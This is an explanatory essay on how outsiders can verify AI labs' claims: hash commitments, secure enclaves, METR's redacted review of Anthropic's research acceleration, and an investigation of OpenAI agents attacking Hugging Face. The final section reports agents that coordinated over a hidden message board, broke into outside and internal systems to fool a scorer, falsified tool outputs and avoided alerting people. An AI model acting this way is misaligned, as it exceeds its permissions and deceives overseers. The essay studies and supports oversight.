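Short documents are easy to guess from their hashes. If a lab hashed only the sentence "The model scored 65 per cent", a reader could find the score by hashing the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, then revealing that number when it reveals the document.

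A dishonest lab could also register two documents, one describing the model as dangerous and the other as safe, and later reveal whichever suited it. If nobody could remove entries from the ledger, readers would at least see that one had never been opened, although it might describe a flaw that had not yet been fixed. Anthropic's ledger keeps the hashes of withdrawn entries.

### Proving which model produced a score

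A hash can identify a document, and it can also identify a model. If a lab hashes the file containing the weights, a verifier can later confirm that it is testing the same checkpoint. But running the test requires both the lab's weights and the verifier's questions, and neither side may want to hand over its part.

The simplest solution is to have verifiers work in a controlled workplace. Charnock and colleagues list measures that auditors in other industries already accept, including accounts that expire automatically, a record of every file opened, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. These measures make a leak less likely, but they can't prove the result is valid, because the lab still runs the computers and could give the verifier a weaker model by mistake or on purpose.

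A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, can provide some proof of a test result. The lab loads its encrypted model and the verifier loads its encrypted questions. The chip runs the test where neither can see it, then issues a signed record of which program it ran. If that program also records the hashes of the model and questions, both sides can see which model got which score on which test. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has broken the chip's protection. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

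A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a result mathematically instead of trusting the chip. Suppose the lab has published a hash of the weights and the verifier has fixed the questions and the scoring rule. The lab runs the model and produces a proof that each step of the calculation, from those weights to the final score, was done correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This is hard to do for large models because the proof has to cover every multiplication. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token does roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, so a test of 10 million tokens involves about 10¹⁸. Charnock and colleagues think such methods probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models.

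Comparing data while it is encrypted already works for simpler tasks. SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, checks each order against a database of hazards this way. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that this keeps customers' designs private and prevents anyone from mining the database for a list of dangerous sequences. But looking for matches takes far less computing than running a large model.

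Even a perfect proof would show only that a stated model produced a stated score. The test could still be badly designed or the elicitation weak, and the lab could use a different model internally. The lab could also have run the test twenty times and proved only the result it liked, unless it had agreed beforehand to report every run.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a lab finds that an unreleased checkpoint correctly answers 78 of 120 (65 per cent) private questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, while virologists who took the same test averaged 40 per cent. The lab concludes that the model could help people with little training do dangerous work.

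On 1 March the lab registers the claim. It writes a file containing the claim, a hash of the checkpoint, the questions, the prompts, the model's answers, the scoring rule, the virologists' results and a long random number. It adds the results of every other biology test it ran on that checkpoint, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing the most striking one. It publishes the file's hash with a short notice saying that the claim concerns biology and that two named teams will check it and report by 30 May, 90 days later. A public archive saves a copy of the notice.

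The lab then sends the encrypted file to the two teams, one from a government laboratory and one from a nonprofit. Everyone who will open it has gone through checks on their identity, expertise and financial interests. The teams confirm that the file matches the published hash and read it on offline computers that record who opens what.

The teams first repeat the lab's test, and the model answers 74 of the 120 questions correctly. Chance could explain the difference from the lab's result of 78. They then write 60 new questions, which the lab never sees, and the model answers 27 correctly, or 45 per cent. The drop might mean that the model was trained on some of the lab's questions, so the teams give the new ones to virologists, who average 30 per cent. The new questions are evidently harder for people too, and the model still outscores the specialists. With 60 questions, the 95 per cent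 confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 33 to 58 per cent, so its lead is probably real but could be small.

Neither team can find out by 30 May whether the model would help beginners in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions alone, besides the time to recruit people and analyse the results. On 30 May the teams publish this statement:

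| Part of the claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint scores about 65 per cent on the lab's questions | Reproduced | 74 of 120 correct on a second run |
| It outperforms virologists at written troubleshooting | Supported by a second method | 45 per cent against 30 on new questions |
| It would help beginners do dangerous laboratory work | Not established | Nobody has run a laboratory trial |
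| The lab's safety filters would stop such help | Not tested | The lab had not finished the filters |

In the statement, the teams also report how far they depended on the lab. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for this purpose and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The teams should therefore not claim to have ruled out that the lab gave them a misleading record. The lab may correct factual errors before publication but cannot change the grades. If the teams disagree about a grade, they publish both grades.

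Part of the rest of the file then becomes public immediately: the scores, the number of runs, the question format, the virologists' qualifications and one harmless sample question. The full questions and most of the transcripts go to a custodian such as IBBIS. Other labs can apply to run the questions on their own models if they promise not to train on them, and DNA manufacturers can apply for any material that would improve their screening. The custodian reviews the restricted material every year and releases anything that defences have made harmless.

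A few transcripts contain instructions that no defender needs. The lab and the custodian may destroy these only if both teams confirm in writing that their grades don't depend on them, and the custodian keeps the hashes and a note of the reason. The drawback is that nobody can examine the destroyed transcripts again. If someone later accuses the lab of having hidden something worse, the custodian can use the hashes to identify a surviving copy, but not to recover the text if no copy survives.

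The plan also needs rules for failed replications and early releases. If the teams could not reproduce the score, the lab might prefer to withdraw the claim, but the notice of 1 March would stay public and the teams would still report on 30 May. If the lab decided in April to release the model early, the teams would publish their findings so far before the release, with the unfinished parts marked as untested, so that the public would hear from them before using the model.

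## What readers learn when the evidence is redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined one of the most important claims about unreleased models, that they are speeding up the development of their successors. If that process accelerates, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

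METR's staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staffing figures and data on how employees used AI. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It reviewed and reanalysed Anthropic's evidence without repeating the tests, so a mistake in Anthropic's scores could have passed into METR's results.

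### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were run on both sets.

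METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At its old pace, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the progress it made in one.

Unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models not yet on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training these models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR could use the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

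Based only on released models, one could have argued that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. thezvi doubted that argument but considered it reasonable until METR added the internal models. With those included, a lasting change in the trend looks more likely than a single jump. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing public models.

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean progress has hardly accelerated, to 2.9. METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

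These assumptions matter more as models approach perfect scores, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks. If the chance of solving a task follows a logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 100 per cent, an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent implies a gain in ability about 18 times as large as an improvement from 50 to 51 per cent. A few mismarked answers near the top of the scale can therefore look like a large change in the model's ability.

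METR also got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview by Forecasting AI Futures, had raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks and so scores higher on them than in Epoch AI's independent tests. Outsiders would have to run the same benchmarks on every company's models, including unreleased ones, to test these explanations.

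The choice of comparison period could also exaggerate the acceleration. METR's overall conclusion compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If the normal pace in the example above were 14 points a year, a rise of 19 would be only about 1.4 times that. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If Anthropic was late to benefit from that change, some of its recent progress may be catching up.

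METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than the figure from the index. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable answers), but a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was less sure whether progress had accelerated as much on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

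### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. If the pace is really 1.3, the same 80 per cent means that AI added only 0.24, and if it is 3, AI added 1.6. The 80 per cent figure is also very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

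The interviews show why the causes are hard to separate. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams. METR was also told that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

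Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff voted by emoji on how much the best internal model helped them. The average answer in October was that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Even if that figure were accurate, Redwood Research's rough formula would put the overall pace of progress at just under 3 times as fast, or between about 1.7 and 4.1 times with the other exponents Redwood considers plausible.

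Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's survey earlier in the year, people said that AI tripled their speed, at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Records of what staff produce don't rely on memory, but they can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, and admitted that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Using Anthropic's public figures, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

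METR therefore needed evidence about the research itself, such as how efficiently Anthropic trained models and where it got stuck. METR had access to much of this evidence, but readers do not.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact anything from the public version that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary of that table and of the report's limits shows roughly how the evidence was divided.

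| Question | What METR could tell the public | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The estimate from the index, its interval and the results of other methods | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Why? | The estimate of 80 per cent, the finding about training compute and some remarks from interviews | Figures for the separate stages of training |
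| Will something slow it down? | METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident | The details of possible obstacles |
| What comes next? | A warning that progress could accelerate further | Forecasts for future models |

The omission of possible obstacles is particularly important because the acceleration may soon end if researchers are about to run out of useful data or computing power for experiments. METR admitted that its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers cannot see what changed METR's mind, so they cannot judge whether it might change again.

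thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, but "most informative" does not have to mean most alarming. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. If so, seeing the evidence might leave some readers less certain than they were after reading the summary. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

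Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, although it was still weighing the pros and cons.

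Commercial sensitivity justifies withholding details of method, as with the research advance behind Mythos Preview. It is a weaker reason to withhold results, such as an estimate of how much one stage of training has sped up, especially since Anthropic had let METR announce that the overall pace had doubled. It also serves Anthropic's interests, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

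McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Since Anthropic decides what is confidential, this analysis could include evidence that METR had to leave out. It would help readers most by giving the figures behind METR's judgements on causes and obstacles. If it gave only conclusions, readers would have Anthropic's opinion alongside METR's, both based on the same evidence that Anthropic had kept private.

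Readers do not always lose this much when companies have the right to redact. METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's statement, but they can examine most of the argument.

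### A public report and its private version

METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The risk report was from August and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that it can act before the danger becomes serious.

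The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's report, in which the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

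"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.3, and the public could not tell which Anthropic meant. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had not published a false number, so only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed how much the public wording left out.

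METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year by then, with varying results. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read drafts with and without redactions, asked for more evidence and agreed that the risk was low. It found the redactions clearly marked and, on balance, justified. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where Anthropic's tests would reveal it. METR thought this unlikely and lowered its confidence only slightly. It also read an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a later review (METR, 2026).

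METR's review in May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

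METR relied partly on private material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have kept these private, but it publicly criticized the report's argument. A verifier that sees secret evidence can therefore still contradict the company that supplied it.

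In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR nevertheless accepted that the risk from the models under review was low. Three verdicts are too few to tell whether Anthropic's models posed little risk each time or METR is too willing to accept the company's conclusion.

### How far a verdict should change a reader's mind

A reader who sees only a verifier's conclusion has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a lab claims that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, and a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the claim is true. The verifier then announces that the claim is true, as it does for 80 per cent of such claims that are true and 10 per cent of those that are false.

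Among 100 claims of this kind, 20 would be true and 80 false. The verifier would confirm 16 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones, so 16 of its 24 confirmations would be correct. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 67 per cent

The verdict has raised the reader's belief in the claim from 20 to about 67 per cent. If the verifier had said the claim was false, belief would have fallen to about 5 per cent. The result depends heavily on how often the verifier confirms false claims.

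| False claims the verifier confirms | Reader's belief after "true" |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent |

In the last row, the verifier confirms true and false claims equally often, so the reader learns nothing from the verdict. Two readers with the same starting belief can therefore reach very different conclusions if they trust the verifier to different degrees, and neither can look up which row is correct. To estimate METR's error rates, someone would need many METR verdicts on claims whose truth later became known.

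Readers have some indirect evidence about whether METR is biased. The May review makes it less likely that METR just repeats what Anthropic tells it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its result is unlikely to reflect what it wanted or expected to see. This lessens the concern that people who study AI risk are too quick to find it. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

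A second verifier would help only if it made different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first verifier's and equally common, a second verdict of "true" would raise a reader's belief from 67 to about 94 per cent. But if both teams relied on the same faulty scores from the company, the second verdict might add nothing. A second team at Anthropic would face this problem if it received the same records as METR.

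Publishing the evidence would make readers less dependent on error rates that nobody can check. Suppose open criticism exposed four out of every five false confirmations without overturning any true ones. The share of false claims that remained confirmed would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and readers would have reason to be about 91 per cent confident in a confirmation that survived the criticism.

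Outsiders can question METR's comparison period, its assumptions about difficulty or the effect of including other developers, because METR reported results for several choices. But they cannot check whether it misread the evidence on obstacles to further progress, or whether 80 per cent is a sensible estimate of AI's share.

People who have to prepare for faster progress get only a general warning. A government can use METR's conclusion to bring forward its plans. But a safety team at another company cannot learn which part of research sped up first at Anthropic, so it doesn't know which sign to watch for at its own company. That information would also tell the company's researchers where to look for gains. Staged disclosure could help, since Anthropic could give the details to a government institute but not to competitors.

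The public also has no lasting record of the evidence Anthropic removed, and McCandlish's post gave no date for releasing any of it. Anthropic could publish a hash of the 100-page report and set a date for releasing more of it, as it does for software flaws. The forecasts would be especially useful, because once the models they concern had come out, they would lose much of their value to rivals and anyone could compare them with what had happened to better judge how reliable METR and Anthropic are.

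### How informed readers responded

The METR staff who worked on the assessment saw the most evidence, and they changed their minds to different extents. Most came to believe that the pace had about doubled, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes disagreements within the team. Publishing all the evidence would therefore probably not have made outsiders agree either, but it would have shown them what the disagreement was about.

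Ajeya Cotra had argued that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard questions. She concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is well above that, although the bottom of its range, 1.3, is the top of his. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought nobody could see that progress had accelerated without the internal models.

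Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed the redactions, METR's limited access and the estimates as low as 1.1, but still found the central result significant. Brinsa accepted METR's account of the acceleration but was more concerned by how little of the evidence the public sees, and how late. The redactions were worth accepting, in thezvi's view, if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation, though he would have liked fewer.

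thezvi changed his view only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer obstacles. People inside the labs had been saying this for some time, and he had believed them. Anthropic had also published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, followed by the 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. With the error rates from the example above, a reader who already gives a claim an 80 per cent chance moves only to 97 per cent when the verifier confirms it. So thezvi's small change of mind is not evidence that he distrusted METR.

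## Investigating an incident from the company's own records

An outside team can't re-run an incident the way it can re-run a capability test. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was carried out by agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and act for long periods on their own. The outcome depended on tens of thousands of them running at once, on flaws in several companies' software and on the state of Hugging Face's live systems. Recreating all of that would mean attacking Hugging Face again. Investigators could run the same model in a simulation, but that would show what it tends to do, which may differ from what it did in July.

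The most useful records for investigating an incident are transcripts, which contain an agent's written reasoning, its commands and the results it received. System logs, messages and interviews with staff also help. In this case nearly all the records were on OpenAI's computers, so the company under investigation supplied the evidence. OpenAI had also encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the attack and said that its own researchers could no longer use it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from running the model to simulate the incident or test explanations of its behaviour.

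### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. Their time there grew to six days over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and some of the messages the agents had sent one another. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, and the team did not know what that search had missed. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August the team proposed a much wider set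 of records, but OpenAI said gathering them would take substantially longer. It chose to go ahead with the existing records and a clear warning about the gaps.

On the second visit the team measured the size of the gaps. The board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so every message on the board should have matched an action in an agent's transcript. The team drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could find the author of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, after allowing for matches the search had missed.

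OpenAI invited the team back on 15 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI used a simple search for any agent that had used the main board during the incident. The team now had about 1,300 transcripts. It drew another 100 messages and believed it had found the author of 99. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 95 to nearly 100 per cent. Many transcripts were missing passages, so METR estimated that together they contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

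This was a good test, but it could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board. The sample came from that board, and OpenAI had selected the new transcripts by looking for agents that used it. METR found some communication elsewhere, which it considered a small minority.

### What the transcripts added

OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It did not say how many agents took part or that they had worked together. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. METR established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents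 were copies of the unreleased model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also gave a different explanation of the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, so they had little need to steal them. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of deceiving it. Many had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted method, a problem that the test's creators estimate affects 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. On this explanation, better protection of the answers would have done little to prevent the attack.

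Readers in July also had little idea whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. An earlier Fortune article (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating. In the transcripts, METR found agents that recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Some reasoned that the task was impossible and that their peers were already taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

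Some of these findings are more certain than others. The figure of 1,200 is close to the number of transcripts the text search produced, and anyone with the same records could repeat that search. The figure of 700 relies on an AI model's judgement of what each agent was doing. The agents' motives are less certain still, because METR inferred them from the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead.

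### What the agreement left out

METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. They covered the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had collaborated or concealed what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

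OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but the team saw only one transcript from before 7 July. On 6 July OpenAI had switched to a new system that did not contain the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, so a later investigation may be able to recover some of those messages.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day as METR's, shows how much these exclusions mattered. OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July agents had gained administrator control of part of its own research systems. These disclosures are easier to believe because they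 embarrass OpenAI. It also made a more reassuring claim, which METR had no mandate to test, that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI drew on METR's investigation to write its report, which METR did not see before publication. Where the two reports agree, they therefore do not count as two independent findings.

In NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the break-in at OpenAI as much more concerning than the one at Hugging Face. NPR reported that OpenAI had not involved outside investigators in the OpenAI part of the incident. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was not an independent verifier because it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

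It soon also mattered whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In September, another group of researchers reported that OpenAI agents, probably a separate group, had been using a German website as a message board since May. The researchers thought OpenAI had known about this and kept quiet. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's questions about the website.

### False entries and an unreliable reader

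In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified tool outputs, so the transcript shows a result that the agent's command did not produce. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. METR found 96 such transcripts and expects there are somewhat more. All the examples it found were small tests and easy to notice. It looked for subtler falsification and found none, but skilful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript.

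A few false outputs would barely change the count of agents and messages, but they could more easily undermine a conclusion that something did not happen. METR saw no agent succeed in altering earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July, but could not rule it out. METR also thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the message board. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that would have made such changes easier.

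The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of them. It once overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that the investigators would have noticed.

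The model's answers also depended on how strictly the investigators defined what they were looking for. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50 per cent. The team relied so heavily on AI that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to NPR. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without that help. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, and comparing the two models' answers would then have helped the team find some of them. People would still have had to read a random sample of transcripts to learn how often either model was wrong.

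### Better records and a second source

Companies could make investigations like this less dependent on trust by setting up their logging before anything goes wrong. They could send logs to a system that neither the agents nor the staff running the experiment can change, ideally one that an outside organisation controls. Each entry could include a hash of the previous one, so that if someone later changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match. Someone could try to hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, but anyone who had already saved a recent hash could detect this. Hashes would not reveal an output that was false when it was logged, so investigators would still have to compare the transcript with a separate record of what the computer did.

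Companies should also keep a complete inventory of the runs they start, listing each run's model, start and end times, and transcript length. A verifier could then see which transcripts were missing or had ended early, and would not have to rely on the company's search.

With such a list, the verifier can choose transcripts at random and check them closely against other records. If someone has altered 5 per cent of the transcripts, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one altered transcript. If only five out of 1,300 have been altered, the chance is about one in three. Random sampling is therefore good for finding widespread problems but likely to miss a few crucial changes, so the verifier should also examine every transcript linked to the most serious events.

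The victim of an attack has records that the company responsible cannot edit. Hugging Face's records provided a second source for only part of this incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably involved. According to OpenAI, when the two companies compared findings, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. These matches are strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

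Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on an outside server the agents had used. In the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face described a single agent and inferred that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's transcripts indicate that there were hundreds of agents and that their main motive was different. A victim's logs can show what an attacker did, but they are much less informative about why the attacker did it or how many agents were involved. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's later account, so that account is less independent than the 16 July disclosure.

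METR relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack. It also checked one date against OpenAI's transcripts, which supported Hugging Face's statement that it had cut off the agents on 13 July. A more demanding check would be to look for a random sample of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions in the transcripts. That could reveal agents that had never used the main message board, which METR's sampling could not.

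### Whether the access was good enough

METR published its own standard for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted for a thorough investigation. The table compares that access with what METR had at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What it had |
|---|---|
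| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly complete transcripts for agents on the main board, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreement |
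| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, plus time to write |

Critics thought this was too little. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, told NPR that the public was relying on developers to assess incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that they had done neither in recent incidents. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Reuters reported in October that METR had admitted its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry influenced their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction.

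The investigators nevertheless stood by their conclusions. They said OpenAI had been forthcoming, had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and had let them in before finishing its own investigation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, called this an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

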